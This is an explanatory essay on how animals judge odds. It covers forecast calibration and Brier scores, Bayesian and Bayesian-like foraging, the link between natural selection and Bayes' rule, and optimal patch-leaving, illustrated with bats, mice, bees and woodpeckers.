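# How animals judge odds: natural selection, foraging and calibrated probability

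## What does it mean for an animal to judge a probability accurately?

Most of what an animal does has an uncertain result. A strike at prey can miss, a patch of ground may hold no seeds, and a noise in the grass may come from a predator. Biologists who study behaviour under such uncertainty compare what an animal does with what would serve it best, given how often each action succeeds. Many species do well by this standard without knowing any mathematics. To say how well, biologists must first define what it means for an animal to judge a probability accurately when it never states one.

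The greater mouse-eared bat can catch insects in flight or pick beetles off the ground. *Echolocating bats prefer a high risk-high gain foraging strategy* reports on 34 tagged bats, whose strikes in the air succeeded more than twice as often as their strikes at the ground. Yet 22 of them preferred the ground, where they probably also run a greater risk of injury and of meeting a predator. The beetles weigh 3 to 20 times as much as the flying prey. Even with failed strikes counted, hunting on the ground yielded 2.5 to 14 times as much energy per unit of time as hunting in the air, and it supplied 85% of the energy the bats gained in a night. Success rates alone would favor hunting in the air, but the bats' preference fits the odds and the payoffs taken together. It is harder to say what odds the bats expect, if they expect any.

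People have had a mathematics for such problems only since the seventeenth century. It traditionally dates from 1654, when Blaise Pascal solved two gambling problems and wrote to Pierre de Fermat. In *Duality*, a chapter of *The Emergence of Probability*, Ian Hacking (2006) finds this story wrong in detail, since both the problems and Pascal's main tool were older, but right in essence, because probability emerged in the decade around 1660. Before that, gamblers had counted the ways dice can fall to work out fair wagers. According to *Chance Combinatorics*, they had no notion of chance as a measure of belief and no precise way to connect their counts with frequencies. Judging the accuracy of a probability requires both, because it means comparing a belief with a frequency.

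### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. They discriminate if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can do either without the other. Suppose three forecasters predict rain over ten days, and it rains on four of the first five days and one of the last five.

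| Forecaster | Chance of rain, days 1–5 (rain on 4) | Chance of rain, days 6–10 (rain on 1) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 20% | yes | yes | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | yes | no | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 100% | 60% | no | yes | 0.26 |

Ben forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day because that is the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

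The last column gives the score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier set out for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its simplest form, it is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. In the first five days, Ann has four gaps of 0.2 and one of 0.8. Their squares are four values of 0.04 and one of 0.64, which average 0.16. The last five days give the same average. Cleo separates the wet spell from the dry one as well as Ann does, but scores worse than Ben, who does not separate them at all.

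A short derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains how this can happen. Group the days by forecast. If a group has forecast *p* and rain falls on a fraction *q* of its days, its average squared gap is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right vanishes only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster who shades a forecast away from the true frequency can only expect to lose by it. Brier wanted this property, because earlier scoring systems had tempted forecasters to state something other than what they believed. Averaging over all the groups, with *w* for each group's share of the days and *m* for the overall frequency of rain, gives

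Brier score = Σ*w*(*p* − *q*)² − Σ*w*(*q* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*).

*Calibration in Context* (2026) labels the three terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. They are 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 for Ann, 0 − 0 + 0.25 for Ben, and 0.10 − 0.09 + 0.25 for Cleo. Weather forecasters usually call the middle term resolution. One reason to keep the names apart is that the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, in its guide *Forecast Verification*, credits a forecast with resolution whenever it sorts days into groups with different outcomes, even if the forecasts are wrong. Someone who gave 20% to Ann's wet days and 80% to the dry ones would earn the same 0.09 as Ann, but would lose four times as much through miscalibration.

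Brier's own example used ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so on the table's scale the two scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

### Reading a probability off an action

Animals don't state probabilities, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour. In the 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey treated belief as a guide to action and measured its strength by the odds at which a person would bet on it. The bet need not involve money: someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they doubted it enough. Ramsey was writing about people, but his method does not depend on speech.

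Suppose an animal loses *c* on every attempt and gains *b* when it succeeds. If the chance of success is *p*, its average net gain per attempt is *pb* − *c*, which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *c*/*b*. To take invented numbers for the bats, suppose a strike uses 2 units of energy, a flying insect contains 4 and a beetle contains 20. A strike is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 0.5 for the insect or 0.1 for the beetle. With success rates of 55% in the air and 25% on the ground, the average strike gains 0.2 units in the air and 3 on the ground.

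Users of weather forecasts face the same threshold. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss that bad weather would cause without it, Palmer and Richardson advise in *Decisions, decisions…!* taking it whenever the probability of that weather exceeds 0.1. An animal that hears something in the grass can apply the same arithmetic, weighing lost feeding time against the loss of its life. The ratio is this simple only if the precaution prevents the whole loss, as NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* explicitly assumes.

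An animal's implied probability is the probability that would make its observed choice the best one, given the payoffs. A single choice only gives a wide range for this probability. If an animal makes an attempt that costs 2 and might bring 10, it behaves as if *p* were above 0.2, which could mean 0.21 or 0.99. If it refuses when the cost rises to 4, the implied probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and if it accepts at a cost of 3, the range narrows to 0.3–0.4. Real animals are inconsistent, so an experimenter repeats each offer many times and looks for the payoff at which the animal accepts about half the time.

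All of this assumes that the experimenter's values for *b* and *c* match the animal's own. If a chance must be at least 30% to be worth taking, a bird that accepts a 20% chance may be overestimating it. The bird may also be hungrier than the experimenter thought, so that a seed is worth more to it. Ramsey faced the same problem with people and dealt with it by first using their preferences among gambles to measure how much they wanted each outcome.

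The testing procedure can also change the probability that an animal's choices imply. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and Schultz (2019), in *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys*, had two male macaques choose between gambles and safe rewards, and fitted a curve to the weight that each probability carried in the choices. When different gambles followed one another in mixed order, the monkeys showed the classical distortion, choosing as if small chances were larger than they were and large chances smaller. When the same gamble came up repeatedly, the curve was significantly different. An implied probability therefore describes an animal in a particular task, and it would be rash to assume it holds in another.

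A refusal is informative only if the animal noticed the offer. Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study*, checked this in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 neurons. They put worms among small patches of bacteria about 20 times more dilute than the food the worms had grown up on. The worms tended to leave the first patches within two minutes and settled down to feed only later. They had noticed the bacteria they left, because they slowed at the edge of a patch on early, brief visits just as they did on late, long ones. The worms settled sooner when the patches were denser, as one would expect if they were weighing the food in front of them against the prospect of something better.

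### Three grades of accuracy

Stronger claims about an animal's accuracy need more evidence. The weakest claim is that the animal gets the *right order*, meaning that it ranks its options correctly by their chances of success. To test this, a researcher can offer two options that have equal rewards and take the same time and effort but differ in their chances of success, and see whether the animal chooses the better one more often. The researcher has to vary the positions of the options between trials, because otherwise a preference for one side could be mistaken for a correct ranking.

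An animal gets the *right side* of the threshold if it attempts when *p* exceeds *c*/*b* and holds back otherwise. To test this, the researcher must know the true chance, *b* and *c*. The test must also include cases on both sides of the threshold, because an animal that always attempts would make no errors if *p* exceeded *c*/*b* in every case.

The strongest claim is that the animal has the *right number*, an implied probability that matches the true one. To show this, a researcher has to vary the payoffs in small steps at several true probabilities and find each time that the animal switches from accepting to refusing where *c*/*b* equals *p*. This would not show whether the animal also has some sense of how sure it is.

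An animal can rank probabilities correctly and still misjudge whether one is above the threshold for acting. Brier published a series of 85 rain forecasts that shows how. When the forecasters gave less than 20%, rain fell 7% of the time. The frequency rose with every step up the scale, so the order was right, but it reached only 40% for forecasts of 60 to 79% and 50% for forecasts of 80% or more. Someone who wanted to act only when the chance of rain was above 60% would have been wrong to act on a forecast of 70%. Like Cleo, the forecasters discriminated but were not calibrated.

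In the other direction, an animal can be on the right side without having the order right, let alone the number. If the threshold is 0.3, an animal that cannot tell a chance of 0.5 from one of 0.9 will still act correctly on both. The extra precision would bring it nothing in that decision. The forecast verification group makes a similar distinction between the quality of a forecast and its value, and gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate and almost useless. I would expect

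 accuracy to matter to an animal only where it changes what the animal does.

### Bayes' rule

The chance of success often depends on something the animal cannot see, and its own results are evidence about that hidden thing. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the correct way to use such evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability that some state of the world *S* holds before the new evidence *A* comes in, and turns it into a posterior, the probability afterwards:

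P(*S* given *A*) = P(*A* given *S*) × P(*S*) / P(*A*).

Suppose that a quarter of the patches in a habitat are rich and the rest are poor. A probe finds food 60% of the time in a rich patch and 20% of the time in a poor one, and for simplicity, probing does not deplete the food. When a forager arrives at a patch of unknown type, its prior probability that the patch is rich is 25%. Out of 100 such patches, the first probe will find food in 15 of the 25 rich ones and 15 of the 75 poor ones. The posterior probability that the patch is rich is therefore 15 out of 30, or 50%, after one success, and 10 out of 70, or about 14%, after one failure.

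The chance that the next probe will find food also changes, from 30% on arrival to 40% after a success or about 26% after a failure. If *c*/*b* is 0.28, a forager that looks only one probe ahead should try the patch, carry on after a success and leave after a failure. These posteriors are calibrated by construction, so half of all the patches where the first probe finds food are rich.

An animal can behave this way without knowing the probabilities involved. McNamara, Green and Olsson (2006), in *Bayes' theorem and its applications in animal behaviour*, imagine a squirrel in a wood where three quarters of the nuts are easy, taking one minute to crack on average, and one quarter are hard, taking five. The longer a nut takes to crack, the more likely it is to be hard. At the start the squirrel can expect to need 2 minutes. After two fruitless minutes it can expect to need about 3.5 more, and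 this figure rises towards 5 as it keeps trying. A squirrel that has learned only how the expected remaining time grows with the time already spent can do as well as possible, even if it never learns that there are two kinds of nut.

Biologists therefore speak of Bayesian-like behaviour, meaning behaviour consistent with combining prior and new evidence by Bayes' rule, whatever the mechanism. McNamara and colleagues think strong evidence for it would show that behaviour changes appropriately when either the prior or the current evidence changes and the other stays fixed. Biologists disagree about the ability behind such behaviour. Valone (2024), in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals*, quotes one group who are surprised that anyone doubts animals' use of probabilistic information, and another who consider the capacity "generally rather poor".

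### Inherited and learned accuracy

An animal's prior has two sources. One is its own experience, such as the share of rich patches among those it has visited. The other is the experience of its ancestors. Where one kind of habitat has been common for many generations, selection can produce animals that act from birth as if they knew how common it is. In *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, such a prior is an adaptation to past environments and need not correspond to anything in the animal's mind.

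An animal's inherited expectations reflect its ancestors' environment, so they can be inaccurate if the environment has changed. Suppose that a quarter of patches were rich in the past and three quarters are rich now. A forager that starts with the ancestral prior and updates it correctly will act, after one failure, as if the patch had a 14% chance of being rich, when the true figure is 60%. If the inherited prior is zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. McNamara and colleagues describe squirrels that may never learn the right defence against snakes because their ancestors met only owls.

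It is hard to separate what an animal has learned from what it has inherited, because an experimenter can change its experience but not its ancestry. Researchers therefore have to compare populations with different histories or test animals that have had no relevant experience. Raine and Chittka (2007), in *The Adaptive Significance of Sensory Bias in a Foraging Context*, tested inexperienced bumblebees from a single local population. They raised nine colonies in the dark from queens caught near Würzburg in Germany, and let 101 workers that had never seen a flower choose between violet and blue artificial ones. The typical worker chose violet 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the colony. The researchers then put the colonies outdoors and weighed the foragers as they left and returned. Colonies with a stronger preference for violet gathered nectar faster, and the most biased brought in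 41% more than the least biased. Violet flowers in the area produced on average 2.3 times as much sugar as blue ones, so the inherited preference appeared to favour the more rewarding colour. This is evidence about the size of a reward, not its probability.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only nine colonies and the correlation only just reached the usual standard of significance (p = 0.045). The figure of 2.3 also depends on a single plant, Himalayan balsam, which supplies about two thirds of the sugar from the fourteen violet species in Raine and Chittka's list. Without it, the violet average falls from about 1,220 micrograms a day to about 450, below the blue average of about 535. Balsam came to Europe as a garden plant in the nineteenth century, so selection has had little time to fit the bees' colour preference to it.

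Later work casts doubt on the preference itself. *A comparative analysis of colour preferences in temperate and tropical social bees* found no strong preference for blue or violet in inexperienced workers of the same bumblebee species when they were trained and tested one at a time. The researchers argued that a real inherited adaptation should appear under a range of conditions. *Colour preference and foraging constancy in the Asian giant honeybee Apis dorsata* found that this species does have a spontaneous colour preference, but that brief experience with one or both colours reversed it.

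## How can natural selection produce good odds without calculation?

An inherited preference, such as the liking for violet that researchers looked for in bumblebees, can match the odds even if no animal estimates them. Natural selection can produce this match when animals differ in how they respond to a cue, pass those differences on to their young, and leave more or fewer young because of them.

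### An inherited threshold

Imagine mice that hear rustles in the grass. A predator causes 10% of the rustles and the wind causes the rest. Predators are usually louder than the wind. Each mouse inherits a loudness threshold. It flees from any rustle at least that loud and ignores the others. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 rustles.

| Loudness | Rustles from predators | Rustles from wind | Chance of a predator | Offspring of mice that flee from this loudness upwards |
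|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 450 | 1% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 250 | 4% | 2.36 |
| 3 | 20 | 130 | 13% | 2.42 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 38% | 2.17 |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 64% | 1.65 |

The last column depends on how many offspring mice lose by fleeing and by ignoring predators. Suppose that a mouse loses 0.01 offspring each time it flees, because it misses feeding time, and 0.2 on average each time it stays put near a predator, because some of these encounters are fatal. A mouse hears 100 rustles in its life and would leave 3 offspring without these losses. In 1,000 rustles, mice with a threshold of 3 flee 285 times, losing 2.85 offspring, and ignore 15 predators, losing another 3. Over a life of 100 rustles, each mouse therefore loses about 0.58 offspring and leaves 2.42.

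Compared with mice that have a threshold of 3, mice with a threshold of 2 flee 260 more times per 1,000 rustles but avoid only 10 more predators, so they lose 2.6 offspring to save 2. Mice with a threshold of 4 save 1.5 offspring by fleeing less, but lose 4 to the 20 extra predators they ignore. Fleeing loses a mouse 0.01 offspring on average and ignoring a predator loses it 0.2, so fleeing leaves more offspring when the chance of a predator exceeds 0.01/0.2, or 5%. The chance passes 5% between loudness 2 and loudness 3.

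Now suppose the population starts with equal numbers of mice with each threshold and of mice that never flee, which leave only 1 offspring each. After 10 generations, 44% of the mice have a threshold of 3 and 34% have a threshold of 2. After 100 generations, these shares are 93% and 7%. Selection quickly removes mice far from the best threshold, but those that leave only 2.5% fewer offspring persist for a long time. No mouse needs to know the base rate, the losses involved or the 5% figure.

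If predators became a quarter as common, they would cause only 4% of the rustles at loudness 3, and the best threshold would rise to 4. The mice already alive would still flee at 3, but the population would adjust over generations if some mice already had the higher threshold or acquired it by mutation. Selection can only work with the variation that exists, which Roche and Sober illustrate in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* with an old biologists' joke that zebras have no machine guns to use against lions.

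### The match with Bayes' rule

The standard description of this process is the replicator equation. In its simplest form, a type's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the mean fitness of the population:

*x*′ = *x* × *w* / *w̄*.

A hypothetical insect lays some of its eggs in dry hollows, where they hatch only in a wet year, and the rest on riverbanks, where they hatch only in a dry year. Three equally common types lay 20%, 50% and 80% of their eggs in the hollows. Each percentage is that type's stake on rain, and in a wet year each type reproduces in proportion to its stake.

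| Stake on rain | Share before | Fitness in a wet year | Share × fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The mean fitness is 0.5, so each new share is twice the figure in the fourth column. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of rain is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and gives each value a prior of one third. After one wet year, Bayes' rule gives posteriors of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. If a dry year follows, the insects' shares and the forecaster's probabilities both become 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. After eight wet years and two dry ones, in any order, the insects' share and the forecaster's probability for 0.8 are both 0.87.

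Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. A type's share of the population before selection corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its share after selection corresponds to the posterior. The type's fitness corresponds to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and the population's mean fitness corresponds to the overall probability of the evidence. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found the match independently and described Bayesian updating as selection without new variation in a fluctuating environment.

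Here the population "updates", while each insect's stake stays fixed. An insect that stakes 80% of its eggs on rain does so all its life, whatever the weather. After the first wet year the population has 62% of its eggs in the hollows, which matches the forecaster's chance of rain for the next year, but no single insect stakes 62%. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) makes the same distinction between models in which individual players reason by Bayes' rule and models in which the replicator equation itself is the update.

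The replicator equation is also more general than Bayes' rule, as both Harper and Shalizi point out. A type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the probability of rain under one hypothesis does not depend on how much anyone believes another. The "posterior" also doesn't have to be about the weather or predators. The mice's shares change by the same formula, but the population converges on the threshold that leaves the most offspring, and the frequency of predators matters only through its effect on how many offspring each threshold leaves.

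*Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) nevertheless concludes that natural selection is literally Bayesian inference, because it counts any process involving a Bayesian update as Bayesian inference. That definition seems too broad. If someone spreads their savings over three accounts with different interest rates, each account's share of the total changes according to the replicator equation, but few people would say that the savings are making inferences. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) points out more generally that many systems with proportional growth have this form.

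Iacovacci adds that the match holds only for pure selection in an infinite population. In a finite one, shares also drift by chance. Mutation also breaks the match, because it can introduce a type that had no share before, while Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. If it rains in 70% of years and no insect stakes 0.7, the 0.8 type takes over in the long run, and the population stays too committed to rain until a mutation introduces a better type. Iacovacci therefore prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments, in which a mutant offspring receives the treatment and its parent serves as the control.

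### Does selection favour Bayesian updating?

A population can follow Bayes' rule even if its members never respond to evidence. In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether evolutionary optimality requires individuals to update by Bayes' rule. His example is an animal that forages where there may be a snake, a leopard or no predator. Its payoffs, in offspring, are as follows.

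| Action | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Without further information, staying put is best, with an average payoff of 5. Now suppose the animal receives a signal that reliably indicates whether a predator is present, but not which kind. When the signal is "safe", the animal should stay put. When it is "unsafe", the probability of a snake rises to 2/3 and that of a leopard to 1/3, so climbing yields 2.67 on average and fleeing 1.33. Over all occasions, an animal that climbs on the unsafe signal averages 6.33. One that flees, to be sure of getting at least 1, averages 5.67, and one that ignores the signal and always stays put averages 5.

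In the general case, a policy assigns an action to every signal. Its average payoff is the sum, over all signals, of the signal's probability times the average payoff of the chosen action given that signal. The action chosen for one signal affects only that signal's term, so the best policy chooses, for each signal, the action with the highest average payoff under the posterior probabilities. Animals whose policy does worse on even one signal leave fewer offspring on average.

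Okasha stresses that an animal can follow the best policy in the example with a rule as simple as "if unsafe, climb", without a prior, a posterior or any belief. An animal with very inaccurate beliefs could also follow the rule, because climbing is better than fleeing whenever snakes make up more than 40% of the predators. An animal that put the figure at 45% and one that correctly put it at 67% would both climb, so selection in this habitat could not favor one over the other.

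Okasha qualifies this conclusion in two ways. The best policy may never have arisen, and a policy's average payoff determines its success only in large populations whose members face separate risks. For example, one mouse may meet a snake while another does not. But a harsh winter affects all the mice, so a policy's success then also depends on how much its payoff varies between generations.

*The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory* (Lo and Zhang, 2021) models such shared risks with animals that live for one season and shelter either by a river or on a plateau. In sunny seasons only those by the river leave offspring, and in rainy seasons only those on the plateau do. Each animal inherits a rule that turns information about past seasons into a probability of choosing the river. Lo and Zhang call the animals "mindless individuals" because they cannot reason or represent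 probabilities. Even so, the rule that comes to dominate is the one a Bayesian with the same information would choose to maximize the population's long-run growth.

The winning rule depends on how many offspring each choice leaves as well as on the odds. If 70% of seasons are sunny, past seasons give no clue to the next one, and a wrong choice leaves no offspring, the winners choose the river 70% of the time. If a right choice leaves 3 offspring and a wrong one leaves 1, then by Lo and Zhang's formula the winners choose the river 90% of the time in the same weather. Anyone who inferred the chance of sun directly from their behaviour would then be wrong by 20 percentage points. Lo and Zhang say that such evolved behaviour fits the environment only as far as it matters for reproduction.

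They also simulated 30,000 generations in climates whose odds drifted, with animals that judged the coming season by the average of the last few. Under most of the conditions they tried, animals did best when they remembered only the last one or two seasons, because older observations had become misleading. This was true even though the simulation imposed no penalty for remembering more. All of this is theory about a choice between two actions, and Lo and Zhang suggest testing it by letting organisms such as bacteria or fruit flies evolve under controlled payoffs.

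### Priors from ancestors

Critics of Bayesian statistics often ask where statisticians get their priors. McNamara and colleagues say animals get theirs from ancestry and experience, building on work that John McNamara and Alasdair Houston published in 1980.

One of their examples is a female choosing a mate. The average quality of males varies from year to year, and by inspecting males she learns whether this year's are good. Her best estimate is a weighted average of the long-run mean and the mean of the males she has seen. If she has seen *n* males, their weight is

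*n* / (*n* + *s*²/*v*²),

where *s*² is the variance among males within a year and *v*² is the variance of the yearly mean. If *s*² is four times *v*², the prior counts for as much as four males. The less the yearly mean has varied in the past, the more males it takes to overrule the prior. In a species that breeds only once, a female has no earlier seasons to remember, so this prior has to come from her ancestors.

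McNamara and colleagues go further and argue that calling behaviour adapted to an ancestral environment essentially means that the animal uses this prior information. On that reading, the claim is close to a definition and doesn't specify how precise the prior is. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, a threshold of 3 is best for any base rate between about 4% and 13%. Mice with that threshold therefore behave as if they knew that predators cause 10% of rustles, but they would behave the same way if they took the figure to be 5% or 12%.

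Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, retells the case of a toad that learns in a single trial not to eat a noxious millipede. If someone rolls metal pellets past the same toad, it swallows one after another until it is too full to jump. The pellets have no bad taste for the toad to learn from, and the rule that small moving things are food presumably worked well enough for earlier toads.

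### Does survival show that beliefs are true?

Some philosophers infer accuracy from survival. W. V. Quine wrote in 1969 that "creatures inveterately wrong in their inductions" have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before they reproduce. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay, 2023) quotes this remark and a stronger claim by Daniel Dennett, that natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs are true. If they are right, survival alone is evidence that a species' members judge their world well.

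Stich replied with an experiment by John Garcia and his co-workers, who gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided the flavour, but not the cage or the size of the food pellets. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. The rats behaved as if the flavour had made them ill, when in fact the radiation had. Stich suspected that the same inference is usually false in the wild too, since rats catch many illnesses unrelated to unusual food, but he knew of no studies that could settle this. His argument does not depend on the answer, because selection could favour the inference even if it were wrong most of the time. A needless aversion does a rat little harm, while a second dose of poison may kill it.

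This is a strong objection to Dennett's guarantee, but it treats beliefs as simply true or false. Suppose an unusual food is to blame for 20% of the illnesses that follow it, and avoiding a harmless food does a tenth as much harm as eating a poisonous one again. A rat that correctly judged the chance at 20% would avoid the food, and four times out of five the food would be harmless. Similarly, the mice with the best threshold flee 285 times, 200 of them from the wind, and perfectly calibrated mice would flee from the same rustles. Frequent false alarms therefore do not show that an animal overestimates danger.

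Nanay, following Peter Godfrey-Smith, distinguishes two ways an animal can be reliable. It can rarely raise a false alarm, or it can rarely miss a real predator. When mice with a threshold of 5 flee, a predator is present 64% of the time, but they flee from only 35% of predators. Mice with a threshold of 3 flee from 85% of predators, but a predator is present only 30% of the times they flee. Which mice do better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Where food is scarce and running burns a lot of energy, selection can favour the mice with the higher threshold.

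An animal that never forms a false belief can still do worse than one that sometimes does. Roche and Sober compare two imaginary frogs that see flies and metal pellets. The first believes "fly or pellet" whenever it sees either, so it is never wrong, and it eats whatever it sees. The second tries to tell them apart, sometimes fails, and eats only what it takes for a fly. In one of their examples, pellets are five times as common as flies, and swallowing a pellet does 40 times as much harm as eating a fly does good. There the second frog does better even if it misidentifies half of the flies and half of the pellets, because it leaves some of the pellets alone. The first frog resembles the forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day, since it avoids error by not discriminating.

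Richard Feldman faults some of Stich's criticisms for relying on unsupported readings of psychological experiments, but agrees with the central point that selection need not favour reliable ways of forming beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick (2014) disagree in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*. They argue against Alvin Plantinga, who holds that if our minds are products of blind evolution, we have no reason to trust them. The rats and the frogs could not support a conclusion as strong as Plantinga's, since both respond to real differences in the world.

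An experimenter may be unable to tell whether a bird overestimates a chance or is just hungry. Natural selection can't separate chances from values either, because it acts only on what animals do. At loudness 3, the chance of a predator is 13% and a mouse loses 0.2 offspring in an encounter, so it loses 0.027 offspring on average by staying put, compared with 0.01 by fleeing. A mouse that behaved as if the chance were 53% and the loss from an encounter only 0.05 would arrive at the same 0.027 and would also flee, because its fourfold overestimate of the danger would cancel its fourfold undervaluing of its life. Errors also cancel in Nanay's example of someone who mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger but eats it anyway, because they also believe that tigers are delicious.

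Errors like these cancel only when they occur together. If the mouse also undervalues its life when deciding whether to cross open ground, but judges the danger there correctly, it will cross too often. A mouse that gets both the chance and the value right does well in both situations. So selection for an accurate probability should be stronger when an animal uses the same estimate, or the same values, in many different decisions. A commenter on the blog post *The evolution of common sense on Scientific American*, who also wrote *When is it selectively advantageous to have true beliefs?* (2001), likewise holds that "better safe than sorry" arguments have a limited scope.

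Nanay takes a different middle position, in which selection favours accuracy in whatever directly guides an action, such as an animal's sense of an apple's location, size and weight. An animal that misjudges the distance will miss the apple, whatever else it believes. A misjudged probability is harder to detect, because a single success or failure is compatible with almost any probability.

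## Do foraging animals leave a food patch when the odds say they should?

An animal searching a patch of food can judge its odds of finding more from a long series of successes and failures. Each success removes some food, so the odds get worse as the animal eats, and eventually it should leave and look for another patch. Biologists can calculate the best time to leave and compare it with when animals actually leave.

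### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, the standard account of when an animal should leave a patch. According to the theorem, an animal gets the most food in the long run by leaving each patch when its rate of gain there has fallen to the average for the whole environment, including the time spent travelling between patches. If it stays longer, it gets food more slowly than it would by moving on, and if it leaves earlier, it gives up food that was still coming in faster than average.

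Suppose that every bush holds 50 berries. A bird finds them at a rate of 10 a minute at first, and the rate falls in proportion to the berries left. If searching itself costs nothing, the formula that Davidson and El Hady (2018) derive in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* gives the best time to stay as

*T* = *A* ln(*r* / *E*),

where *r* is the initial rate, *E* is the average rate for the environment and *A* measures how slowly the bush runs down (here, 5 minutes). The average depends in turn on how long the bird stays, so the two have to be solved together. If the next bush is one minute away, the bird should leave after 2.9 minutes, when it is finding 5.6 berries a minute. If the next bush is five minutes away, it should stay for 5.7 minutes, until the rate is down to 3.2. A rare bush with twice as many berries deserves another 3.5 minutes in either case, which brings it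 down to the same level as the others.

Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026) list the theorem's assumptions in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*. There must be many patches, so that the animal does not return to one it has just emptied, there must be no competitors or predators, and the animal must have complete information. Because the researchers let live pigeons go back and forth between only two feeding platforms, they do not treat return visits as evidence against the theorem.

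Complete information is the hardest assumption to meet. A forager has to compare its intake in the patch with the average for the habitat, and it is usually uncertain about both (Eliassen, 2009). Food also tends to come in separate items, so a bird that has found three berries in the last minute may be in a rich bush or may have been lucky in a poor one.

### When patches look alike

In 1977, Allan Oaten modeled foraging in patches that look the same but hold different amounts of food. The forager knows how the amounts vary across the environment, and it uses this knowledge as a prior that it updates by Bayes' rule as it searches. Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, shows how to compute the best policy. The forager should stay as long as some way of continuing would yield more food per unit of time, on average, than the best long-run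 rate it could achieve by moving on.

The calculation works backwards from the last spot in the patch. For every number of items the forager might have found by then, it determines whether that spot is worth searching. It then does the same for the spot before, and so on back to the first. The best long-run rate is unknown at the start, so Green guesses a value and adjusts it until the resulting policy's rate matches the value used to calculate it.

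This policy can differ greatly from leaving when the immediate prospects fall below average, because by searching a patch a forager also learns whether the patch is worth searching. An experiment with woodpeckers shows how much this information can matter.

### Lima's woodpeckers

Lima (1984), in *Downy Woodpecker Foraging Behavior*, let free-roaming downy woodpeckers search small logs for food hidden in drilled holes. Each log had 24 holes, and all the logs looked alike. The birds experienced one of three environments. In each, half the logs were empty and the rest all had the same number of filled holes. The birds visited dozens of logs over several weeks, so they had a chance to learn what a log might contain. Valone gives the best number of holes to search before leaving an empty log and the average number the birds searched. The last column follows from Bayes' rule.

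| Filled holes in logs with food | Best number of empty holes to search | Birds' average | Chance that food remains at the best leaving point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 24 | 1 | about 1 | 0 |
| 12 of 24 | 3 | about 4 | 10% |
| 6 of 24 | 6 | about 6 | 12% |

If 12 of the 24 holes contain food, the chance that the first three searched are all empty is 12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22, or about 11%. In an empty log it is 100%. Since both kinds of log are equally common, the posterior probability that the log contains food is 0.11/1.11, or about 10%. A fourth empty hole lowers it to 4%. If only six holes contain food, the chance that the first six searched are all empty is 14%, which gives a posterior of 12%.

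Under the best policy, a bird therefore abandons some logs that still contain a dozen seeds. Green thinks flying to the next log takes about as long as searching four holes. If it takes exactly that long, a bird in the environment with half-full logs can get about 0.33 seeds in the time it takes to search a hole by leaving after three empty holes but searching the whole log once it finds a seed. After two empty holes, it can expect 0.39 seeds per hole by trying one more and searching the rest of the log if that one has a seed. After three, it can expect only 0.32, which is less than the 0.33 it gets overall, so it should leave.

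When a bird arrives at a log, the chance that the first hole contains a seed is only 25%. If the bird compared this with the average of 0.33 seeds per hole, it would leave every log without searching it. The first holes are worth searching because finding one seed would mean that there are eleven more.

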